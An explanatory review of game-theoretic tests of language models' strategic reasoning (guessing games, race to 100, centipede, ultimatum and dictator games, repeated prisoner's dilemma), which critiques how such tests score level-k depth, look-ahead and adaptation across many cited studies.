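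The equilibrium guess of 0 usually loses. If the average guess is 30, the target is 20, and any guess between 0 and 40 is closer to it than 0 is. Affonso gives about 37 as the typical human guess in a first round, which puts the target near 25. A score that rewards closeness to 0 would therefore rank the models in the wrong order for a game against people.

For the same reason, one guess cannot show how deeply a player can reason. A player who can manage only two steps of reasoning will guess 22, and so will a player who could manage twenty but expects everyone else to stop at one.

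Kim tested this in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (October 2025). Each of 28 models played the game 150 times, and the prompt described the opponents as humans in 50 games, "other AI models" in 50 and "AI models like you" in 50. In 21 of the models, the guess depended on the opponent, with a median of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. A tester would have placed these 21 models at about level 2 if the prompt had mentioned only human opponents, and would have called them fully rational if it had mentioned only AI models.

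Kim takes the pattern as evidence of self-awareness. A simpler reading is that the models expect AI players to reason further than people do. Only the change from "other AI models" to "AI models like you" concerns the model itself, and it lowered the guess by just 1.15 points on average, with a median change of zero. GPT-4.1 nano, one of the seven remaining models, typically guessed 0 against everyone. This would look like perfect reasoning on a scale based on equilibrium, though it would do badly against people.

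Some models don't seem to adjust to other players at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger models reached higher levels in the guessing game, up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the smaller ones played a fixed level whatever the others did. It attributes this to models retrieving the level that their training text associates with that kind of game. If so, the guess measures a model's familiarity with the game as much as its ability to predict other players.

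The model ranking in Lee and Kader's 2024 study is out of date, but the study is still a good example of how to run such a test. They collected 100 separate answers from each model in an eleven-player version of the game. Before that, they asked each model for its best choice given the other ten numbers. GPT-3.5 got this right only 8% of the time, so its guesses in the real game are weak evidence of what it predicted the other players would choose.

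They also changed the target to four-thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning raises the guess, towards an equilibrium of 100. They also used the 11–20 money request game, in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, with a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. The natural starting point is 20, and each step of reasoning lowers the request by one, because the best reply to 20 is 19 and the best reply to 19 is 18.

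Lee and Kader summarised the answers by fitting a cognitive hierarchy model, which is related to level-k but assumes that each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The fit gives a single figure, the average number of reasoning steps. The human figures come from earlier experiments.

| Player | Target two-thirds | Target four-thirds | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
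| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| o1-preview | 4.38 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.35 | 3.14 |

o1-preview is far ahead of people in the first column and far behind them in the last, so these numbers don't measure a general depth of reasoning. Lee and Kader suggest that the models had seen many versions of the game in which the numbers go down and few in which they go up.

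The fitting method also distorts the results. Claude 2.1 often asked for 17 in the 11–20 game, which is level 3, but almost never asked for 18. The method fits a distribution clustered around a single level, so its best estimate for this two-peaked pattern was zero.

Even the 11–20 game leaves some answers ambiguous. It has no equilibrium in single actions, and in its mixed equilibrium players ask for 15 or 16 half the time and for 17 to 20 the rest. A request for 16 could therefore come from a level-4 player, someone playing the equilibrium mix, or someone who chose the middle of the range. Lee and Kader suspected that Claude Instant, whose answers were split about evenly between 15 and 16, was choosing the middle of the range.

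All six models could find the best reply in the 11–20 game when told the opponent's number, but most didn't apply that skill repeatedly without being told to. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) used a program to handle the repetition. It asked an older model, Llama 2 70B, for a strategy, then asked it to respond to that strategy, simulated the results and repeated the process. The final strategies were stronger and harder to exploit than the ones the model gave when asked directly.

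Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, also used payoff tables to measure levels of reasoning. They had six models play one another for 30 rounds on each of fifteen tables, eleven of them randomly generated, and fitted two versions of the hierarchy. The average level ranged from 0.44 to 1.25, depending on the model and the version. It rose when the models could see earlier rounds, though this may reflect learning from the opponent's moves rather than deeper thought about the payoffs. For five of the six models, it fell when they first discussed the game with another copy of themselves.

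Liu and colleagues fitted levels because points can be a poor measure of reasoning. In one of their examples, two players lose 8 each if both choose A and get 1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose one player tosses a coin to decide, and the other correctly predicts that the choice will be random. The second player's best response is B, which averages 0.5, while A would average −1.5. When the second player chooses B, the coin-tosser averages 3, far more than the better reasoner.

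But a small payoff table may have too few actions to reveal a player's level of reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 all defect. No table with only two actions can separate all three levels, so low fitted levels may be partly due to the games.

### Games that separate the levels

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) turned this problem into the design rule that every level a test covers must lead to a different action. Some games that researchers have used to measure depth break this rule. Suppose two players each claim part of a pool of ten coins and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a level-0 player claims eight, level 1 claims the remaining two and level 2 claims eight again, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0.

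They adapted three known games and invented a fourth. The table shows the action at each level in two of these four games, next to the older games.

| Game | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess two-thirds of the average | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Guess four-thirds of the average | 50 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 11–20 game | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
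| Modified 11–20 game | 70 | 68 | 66 | 64 | 62 |
| Ring 11–20 game | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 |

In the modified game, players ask for 50 to 70, and the largest bonus goes to a request exactly 2 below the opponent's. The published answers to the original game therefore no longer work. However, a model could still get every level right by subtracting 2 each time, without predicting what the opponent will do.

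That shortcut fails in the ring game. Five players sit in a circle and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. Players score the number they chose, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number, or plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. If both neighbours choose 20, the best choice is 17, which scores 17 + 10 = 27. If they choose 17, the best choice is 14, and if they choose 14, it is 11. But if they choose 11, choosing 8 scores 18, while choosing 18 scores 21. A model that kept subtracting 3 would be wrong from level 4 onwards.

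Zhang and Sarkar dealt with the ambiguity about beliefs by telling the model how deeply its opponent reasoned, so each trial had one right answer. They tested reasoning levels 1 to 10. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro gave the exact answer in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. In the ring game, a model that only extended the early pattern would have scored about a third, so these three probably did more than that.

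Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 41% to 54%, but 91% to 100% of its answers were within one level of the right one. The individual best replies in its written reasoning were correct, but it usually stopped one step too early when the target was above level 4. The prompts also changed above level 4, from describing the opponent in words to naming its level, so either the depth or the new wording could be the cause. Stopping one step early is a much smaller fault than that of the 2024 models, which could find one best reply but seldom chained several.

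Zhang and Sarkar also ran a version closer to real play, in which the model had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. With the least noisy histories, accuracy stayed at 80% or more in the modified 11–20 game. It was 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction where both sides pay their bids, and under 3% in a game where players make competing demands for a prize of 20. Some of the errors were clearly the models' own, because they correctly identified an opponent as naive and then reasoned several steps too far.

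The very low scores probably reflect the marking more than the models' ability. In the demand game, if the two demands total more than 20, the player with the lower demand earns 80% of it and the other earns nothing. A level-2 opponent's ideal demand is 18, so only 17 counts as correct. But the opponents in these histories make mistakes, and by Zhang and Sarkar's formula this one demands 18 only about 43% of the time and usually demands less otherwise. Demanding 17 therefore earns about 5.8 on average, while demanding 14 earns about 10, so a model that made the best use of the history would get no credit.

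In the auction, the same calculation for a level-2 opponent gives a best bid one above the accepted answer. That fits the results, since accuracy in the auction rises to between 78% and 90% when answers one level away also count as correct. A tester who shows a model noisy past play should calculate the best reply to that play, including the noise, and score the model against that reply.

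## Turn-taking games: testing look-ahead

A level-k player has to guess how far ahead the others are thinking. When players take turns, a player can often use a later player's payoffs to work out what that player will want to do, instead of guessing. Turn-taking games can therefore test look-ahead, which is working out where a move leads before making it. But a game tests look-ahead alone only if players have no other reason to choose a different move, and some of the best-known sequential games don't meet this condition.

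### Backward induction and empty threats

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either start a price war, which leaves each firm with −1, or share the market, which gives each firm 1.

Backward induction starts from the last decision. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −1 from fighting and 1 from sharing, so it shares. The entrant can foresee this, so it is choosing between 0 for staying out and 1 for entering. It enters, and each firm gets 1.

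The incumbent would rather keep its 2 points, so it might threaten to fight any entrant. If the entrant believes the threat, its best response is to stay out, since 0 is better than −1. Planning to fight then doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, because it never has to carry out the plan. Staying out and planning to fight are therefore best responses to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 2 points less by fighting than by sharing.

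Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten developed in 1965, rules out such threats. In a game like this one, a subgame is everything that can follow from a given decision point. Strategies are subgame-perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) calls this a natural refinement of Nash equilibrium for games in which players see every earlier move. Fighting is not a best response in the subgame after entry, so only the equilibrium with entry and sharing is subgame-perfect. *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (2026) points out that the requirement covers promises as well as threats and still holds after a player has departed from the plan.

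The entrant's choice alone is weak evidence about a model's look-ahead. If the entrant expects a fight with probability *p*, entering is worth −*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 2*p*, so staying out is correct whenever *p* is above one half. A model that stays out may have failed to look ahead, or it may expect a spiteful incumbent. To help separate these explanations, a tester can also have the model play the incumbent after entry, a decision that requires no look-ahead. A model that shares as the incumbent but stays out as the entrant probably didn't consider what it would do as the incumbent. If it fights as the incumbent, staying out as the entrant is consistent with expecting a fight.

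### The race to 100

Some games, such as the race to 100, avoid this ambiguity. Starting from 0, two players take turns adding a whole number from 1 to 10 to a shared total, and whoever brings it to exactly 100 wins.

A player who brings the total to 89 is sure to win, because the opponent must then bring it to a number from 90 to 99, and the player can reach 100 from any of those. By the same reasoning, a player who reaches 78 can always reach 89 on the next turn. Working backwards in steps of 11 gives all the winning totals: 1, 12, 23, 34, 45, 56, 67, 78, 89 and 100. The first player can therefore always win by opening with 1 and then adding 11 − *n* whenever the opponent adds *n*.

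This strategy works against any opponent, so beliefs about the opponent don't matter. Generosity rarely matters either, because the race is a zero-sum game.

Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, had 206 chess players, including 26 grandmasters, play the race at two American tournaments. They counted a game as solved from the point where one player reached a winning total and then made no mistakes. Only 12.6% of the games were solved at the opening move. In another version, players could add only 1 to 9, which makes the winning totals 10, 20, 30 and so on, and 57.3% of games were solved at 10, the earliest possible point. The reasoning is almost the same, but the pattern of tens is much easier to notice. A player can therefore do well by spotting a pattern, even in a game designed to test look-ahead.

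The version with steps of 1 to 10 also shows how far ahead the players could look. Among players with a chance to take 89 in a game that nobody had yet solved, 75% took it. The share fell to 20% at 78, 5% at 67 and 3% at 56. These figures understate the group's ability, because the best players had often solved their games by then, but the drop is still steep.

A tester can draw the same curve for a model by starting the race at different totals. From 95, the model only has to add 5 to win. From 80, it has to identify 89 as a winning total, and from 70, it has to identify 78. If the model searches ahead move by move, its accuracy should fall as the starting total gets lower. If it uses the rule about steps of 11, its accuracy should stay about the same.

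A small change to the game can make the memorised rule fail. Suppose neither player may bring the total to 56. Then 55 becomes a winning total, because the opponent can only move to a total from 57 to 65, and the player can reach 67 from any of those. The earlier winning totals become 44, 33, 22 and 11. With the total at 40, a model using the standard rule will add 5 to reach 45, and its opponent can then move to 55. A model that looks ahead will instead add 4 to reach 44.

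### The centipede game

The centipede game is a more famous test of backward induction, and a much worse one. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. Each pass doubles the money available but gives the other player the chance to take the larger share. Levitt and colleagues used these payoffs:

| Game ends | Player who stops it | Player A gets | Player B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
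| Step 1 | A | $4 | $1 |
| Step 2 | B | $2 | $8 |
| Step 3 | A | $16 | $4 |
| Step 4 | B | $8 | $32 |
| Step 5 | A | $64 | $16 |
| Step 6 | B | $32 | $128 |
| After step 6 | Nobody | $256 | $64 |

B should stop at step 6, because stopping pays B $128 and passing pays $64. That would leave A with $32, so A should stop at step 5 and take $64. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so A should stop immediately. The players then get $5 in total, although $320 was available. By the same reasoning, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round should defect in every round.

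Passing is the better choice if a player has even a little trust in the other. Suppose A passes at step 1, planning to stop at step 3. A gets $16 if B passes and $2 if B stops, so passing pays more on average than taking $4 if there is more than a one in seven chance that B passes. The threshold is the same at every step up to the fifth.

*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) divides the usual explanations of why people pass into two groups: they can't carry out the backward induction, or they care about the other player's payoff. Levitt and colleagues add that a selfish player with perfect look-ahead may also pass if enough other people do.

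They could compare these explanations because the same chess players played both the centipede game and the races. Player A stopped at step 1 in only 3.9% of the centipede games, and none of the 16 grandmasters who moved first did so. Players who passed at step 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they could have taken by stopping.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at step 1. Across all their decisions, the fifteen stopped about 16% of the time, compared with about 15% for the 87 players who had shown no skill in the races and about 30% for the players in between. Fifteen is a small group, but there is no sign that better look-ahead makes people stop earlier.

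Two of the fifteen reached step 6, and both passed, giving up $64 in a decision that required no look-ahead. One grandmaster explained his own decision to pass: "But this man is my friend. I can trust him. I will continue." Levitt and colleagues note that tournament players often agree to draws or to share prize money.

An earlier experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had found the opposite, with 69% of chess players stopping at step 1, including all 26 grandmasters who had the chance. Levitt and colleagues had tried to copy that design closely. The two groups probably did not differ so much in their ability to look ahead, so a difference in what players expected of one another seems a more likely explanation.

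The order of the games also affected how well pairs played. In the version with steps of 1 to 10, pairs who played a race first solved the game at the opening move 20.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% for pairs who began with the centipede game. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game made players think the session was about cooperation. A tester can avoid similar carry-over in a model by starting a new conversation for each game.

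### Language models in the centipede game

Researchers still use the centipede game to grade models' reasoning. Affonso includes two versions in a "strategic depth" score and grades models on how closely they follow backward induction. This scoring counts a pass as a mistake even if the model passed because it predicted that its partner would pass too.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on two versions of the game without letting them reason before answering. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and a player who stops the game takes three-quarters of it. If nobody stops within six steps, each player gets 0 in one version and 140 in the other. The backward-induction solution is to stop at step 1 in both versions.

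GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B stopped almost every time at most steps, as a player who looks ahead would. But when Saponara and colleagues asked the models six questions about the rules, these two had less than a 23% chance of answering all six correctly. GPT-5.4 Nano almost always failed a question about what player B gets if B passes at step 2 and A stops at step 3. The answer is 30, and B needs that number to see why it might be better to stop at step 2 and take 60.

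GPT-5.1 did the reverse. It was among the five models with more than a 97% chance of answering all the questions correctly, yet it passed at every step when the game ended in an equal split. A selfish player would stop at either of the last two steps, whatever it believed about the other player. At step 5, player A gets 150 by stopping and at most 140 by passing, and at step 6, player B gets 180 by stopping and 140 by passing. So GPT-5.1 was not trying to maximise its own points. The prompt hadn't told it to, only to make the choice it most preferred. When the final outcome was 0 for both players, GPT-5.1 was much more likely to stop in the second half of the game, which suggests that it took the ending into account.

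Scoring these models by how early they stopped would rank Nano well above GPT-5.1 in look-ahead, but their answers to questions about the rules suggest the opposite. If a tester has to use a centipede game, the most useful additions are questions like these, a stated goal, and a description of how the other player will behave.

### Separating strategy from generosity

In the ultimatum game, the proposer has to look one move ahead, because the responder can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. If the responder cares only about money, it will accept any positive amount, so the subgame-perfect offer is the smallest one possible. People usually offer about 40% of the money, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

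A model's high offer in the ultimatum game can reflect either generosity or an attempt to avoid rejection. The dictator game removes the responder's power to reject, so comparing a model's offers in the two games should show how much of its ultimatum offer is strategic. If it gives away 10% as a dictator and offers 37% in the ultimatum game, it probably added the extra 27 percentage points to avoid rejection.

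*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) makes this comparison with ten models and five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The table shows the average share offered at the 200-rupee stake.

| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 10% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 35% |
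| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 18% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 47% | 0.5% |

Polachek and colleagues class the first five models as strategic because they offered more in the ultimatum game, and conclude that the other five failed to distinguish between the two games. This classification does not hold at every stake. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered less in the ultimatum game at the highest stake, and Sonnet 4.5 offered twice as much in the ultimatum game as in the other game at 2,000 rupees. The study also names two models inconsistently, listing GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 among the versions it ran but reporting results for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 instead.

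The wording of the prompts raises a larger doubt about whether Kimi K1.5 overlooked the responder's power to reject. Both prompts, following an earlier experiment with people, advised the proposer to offer the minimum. The ultimatum prompt also gave a full argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. Kimi may have given away half the money when the other player was powerless, and accepted the argument when the other player had a choice. That would be odd, but Kimi could have done it while knowing that the responder could reject the offer. When Polachek and colleagues added a second instruction to respond like a human, Kimi's average ultimatum offer rose by about 30 percentage points.

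DeepSeek-R1's results show a problem with using the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers to measure look-ahead. The model gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, the offer that backward induction gives for two selfish players. A model that always played this way would have a gap of one rupee between the games. A large gap therefore shows that a model predicts people will reject low offers, which is useful but is not the same as look-ahead.

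A tester can describe the responder's behaviour in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to guess it. Suppose the players are dividing 100 points, and the responder accepts an offer of 10 points 30% of the time, 30 points 80% of the time and 50 points every time. The proposer then earns an average of 27 points (0.3 × 90) by offering 10, 56 points (0.8 × 70) by offering 30 and 50 points by offering 50. A proposer trying to earn as much as possible should offer 30 in this ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. If the model offers 50 in the ultimatum game, the tester can rule out a mistaken belief about the responder and use the model's offer in the dictator game to check whether generosity explains the choice.

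### How far ahead models look

In 2023, Gandhi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex on 35 sequential games in which each player had two actions. Without examples, the model found the best response in 21 of them, not far above the 17 or 18 expected from tossing a coin. When told to think step by step, it found 19. It found all 35 after seeing two easier games with worked solutions that went through the possible outcomes and compared their values. In games with two stages, the same method raised its score from 9 to 27 out of 30.

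Codex could evidently carry out a search when shown how, but it rarely set one up on its own. The opponent was also naive, so finding the right answer didn't require anticipating a player who looked ahead.

Newer models need no such help in small games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested models on tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. In tic-tac-toe and Nim, it checked every move against a program that searches the whole game. It left out positions in which every legal move was equally good, since these can't distinguish good players from bad ones. The opening of the race to 100 with steps of 1 to 9 is such a position, because the first player loses to perfect play whatever it adds.

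GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played Nim perfectly and tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Smaller models chose a best move in tic-tac-toe between 88% and 99.5% of the time, and disguising the rules usually had little effect on these scores. But Nim, like the race to 100, has an arithmetic rule that gives the winning move without search, so perfect play is weaker evidence of look-ahead than it seems.

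Connect Four has far more positions, and the three strongest models lost badly to a program that simulated 5,000 continuations before choosing a move. Each model played it ten times and won none of the games. The models made between 6 and 14 moves per game on average, whereas a game between perfect players lasts 41 moves, counting both players. They won every game against an opponent that moved at random, so they could follow the rules and complete a line of four.

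Ten games per model is a small sample. The first player can always win Connect Four with perfect play, so a perfect opponent would have won the half of the games in which the models moved second. But the program was not perfect, and the models also lost the games in which they moved first. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the result may be out of date for the best ones.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) also reports that performance fell as the number of steps grew, although three of the models did well in most settings. A longer game gives a model more chances to lose track of the position as well as more moves to foresee, so this decline doesn't by itself show a limit on look-ahead.

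Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, measured how far ahead models look in the reasoning they write before each move. The models played a relative of Connect Four in which players may place a piece on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board. The researchers used GPT-5 to list every sequence of moves considered in 9,696 pieces of reasoning by 14 models. The longest sequence in each piece averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model and counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 moves ahead in the same game, but it inferred this by fitting a mathematical model to their choices rather than from written reasoning.

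Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues had accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to how often they won. They then tested whether the models used the deeper moves they had written down. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5, but the opponent's best reply cuts its value to 1. Move B looks worth 3, and the best reply cuts it to 2. B is therefore the better move, but a player who ignores the replies will choose A.

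For every model analysed, a formula that ignored the replies predicted the choices better than one that used them. When only one formula was right, it was the one without replies 1,236 times and the one with replies 512 times. Further support came from deleting parts of the written reasoning, which showed that the chosen move depended mostly on the passages about immediate moves. For people playing the same game, the formula that used the replies had predicted better.

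Chen and colleagues could not include the leading closed models in this analysis because the companies behind them release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The result is still a reason not to grade look-ahead by reading a model's reasoning, since a model can write out a long line of play and then choose a move as if it had not. A tester can check the choice directly with positions like the one with moves A and B, where the opponent's reply makes the move that looks best at first the wrong one.

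## Repeated games: testing adaptation to an opponent

When the same players meet repeatedly, they can use each round to learn about one another and to reward or punish earlier choices. A good player therefore has to learn from the opponent's moves and consider how the opponent will react to its own. How much that reaction should matter depends on how long the game is likely to last and what the players know about when it will end.

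### When cooperation pays

In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. After every round, the game continues with probability δ. The opponent uses permanent retaliation (grim trigger), which means it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

A player who always cooperates expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

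3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least one half. Delaying the first defection doesn't change the answer, since the player faces the same comparison in whichever round it defects.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a machine, gives it as (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), where *T* is the payoff for defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection. With that study's payoffs of *T* = 37, *R* = 30 and *P* = 17, the threshold is only 0.35.

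Even above the threshold, always defecting is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating alone. The threshold also changes with the opponent's strategy. Tit-for-tat cooperates again as soon as the other player has cooperated, so a player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This earns more than steady cooperation unless δ is at least two-thirds.

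Players who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect. Since they will defect then whatever happened earlier, nobody can punish a defection in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives this proof for a donation game, in which one player gives up some of its own payoff to help another.

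The proof assumes that both players reason this way, which a programmed opponent may not do. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, while cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 27 + 5 = 32. A tester who marks every cooperative move as a mistake would therefore penalise the best response to tit-for-tat.

Players can't use backward induction if they don't know which round is the last, because the reasoning starts from that round. Cooperation can then be reasonable if they think another round is likely enough. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* therefore does not count cooperation as an error in a 15-round game where the models did not know the number of rounds.

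### Do models respond to the horizon?

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested continuation probabilities above and below one half. In their main tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini played each other and ten programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation. The prompt included the payoffs above, the history of the match, the chance that the game would end after each round, and the goal of maximising the total score.

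The table compares the models' cooperation rates with the expected points from always cooperating and always defecting against an opponent that retaliates permanently. The expected points don't account for the tournaments' cap of 30 rounds per match.

| Chance of ending after each round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
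| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini played in line with the calculation, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least advantageous. In at least one written explanation, GPT-4o mini mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end, then argued for cooperating because this "could foster trust".

After each of a tournament's five phases, strategies with higher average scores gained copies and the others lost them. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had no copies left after two phases. Yet their average scores per move were almost equal, at 2.207 and 2.171, probably because GPT-4o mini played only in the early phases, when many opponents still cooperated, while Gemini later played mostly against defectors. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once,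 but the gap in cooperation is too large for a few unlucky matches to explain.

A model can also react to a game's stated length without working out what that length implies. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, groups of four play a public goods game. Each player has 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a shared pot returns 0.4 to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group gains. Qwen 2.5 models cooperated more when the prompt described an indefinite game than when it described a finite one. But they kept contributing in the last round, even when told it was the last. The paper concludes that they associated each type of game with a level of cooperation instead of reasoning back from the end.

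Testers should therefore look at the last round as well as comparing long games with short ones. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round nine and never in round ten, so it passes this check. Its opponents were programmed strategies. Against tit-for-tat or permanent retaliation, its pattern is the 32-point plan described above, while a model that also cooperates in round ten gets 30. Whether a model takes the ending into account therefore has little effect on its total score.

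Rankings can also depend on how long the game is expected to last. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the continuation probability, the chance that a repeated trust game goes on after each round, from 0.70 to 0.95, and the order of the models changed noticeably. Most models earned the most per round at about 0.925, where a game lasts 13 rounds on average. Longer games helped some models and hurt others.

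### Seeing a pattern and acting on it

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., first released in 2023 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) tested whether models could adapt to simple patterns. In the published version, five models played 144 types of two-player game for ten rounds each. Each model's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had tried to maximise its payoff. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in "biased" games, in which the players want to match each other but prefer different outcomes.

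These two figures are hard to compare. In the group's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 8 points, mutual defection gives each 5, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 0. Two steady cooperators therefore score 0.8 each, while a model that exploits a steady cooperator scores 1. In Battle of the Sexes, the best-known biased game, players get 10 and 7 points if they match on one option, 7 and 10 if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Players who coordinate perfectly by taking turns average 8.5 points, so they score only 0.85.

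Better evidence of poor coordination came from games against a programmed opponent that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so it matched the opponent only half the time and averaged 5 points per round. Following the pattern would have averaged 8.5. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the opponent's next move, its predictions were correct from round five onwards, but it still didn't alternate. When they had it predict the move and consider the outcomes before each choice, it began alternating in round five.

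In the prisoner's dilemma, the same group paired GPT-4 with an opponent that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, and changing the story or the labels made little difference. Defecting is the best response to a player who will cooperate whatever happens, so this need not be a failure to adapt. When the researchers described the opponent's plan in advance, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns 5 + 90 = 95 points, compared with 72 for cooperating throughout. According to the 2023 version of the study, GPT-4 did resume cooperating, in round three, when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

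In the published study, 195 people also played both games against GPT-4. In Battle of the Sexes, they coordinated more often and scored higher when GPT-4 predicted their move before choosing its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, with no detectable change in people's scores.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, shows that a player who predicts the opponent's next move and best-responds to it can reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. But this method cannot sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to either move, so predicting the next move cannot explain GPT-4's extra cooperation with people. GPT-4 may have considered later rounds or valued the joint outcome.

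Kang compared the methods by having Qwen 3.5 27B play against itself in five repeated games. As expected from the theory, the model could sustain cooperation that depended on future rewards when it inferred the opponent's whole strategy and compared plans for the rounds ahead. It generally could not do so when it predicted one move at a time.

### Recognising the rule behind the moves

A player who only counts an opponent's past moves can be misled. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If it chooses at random with those frequencies, the best reply is always paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. But the opponent may instead be copying the player's previous move, and the player may have been choosing rock half the time. If the player then always chooses paper, every round after the first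 is a draw. A player who recognises the rule can win every round by choosing whatever beats its own previous move.

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* tests whether models can identify a player's strategy from a record of moves. Seven models received between 100 and 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and a list of strategies the players might be using. Sixteen of the strategies played each move with a fixed frequency, and three reacted to the opponent's last move. A simple statistical program, which picked the strategy most likely to produce the observed moves, identified every player correctly. The models made many errors, and six of the seven were significantly worse at identifying reactive players than fixed-frequency ones. All seven became less accurate on the fixed-frequency players as the history grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the errors.

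In another experiment, the models also had to continue the game as the players they had identified. They got 282 strategies wrong, but in 41.8% of these cases the move frequencies were within about two percentage points of the correct ones. A tester who compared only frequencies would have counted these cases as successes.

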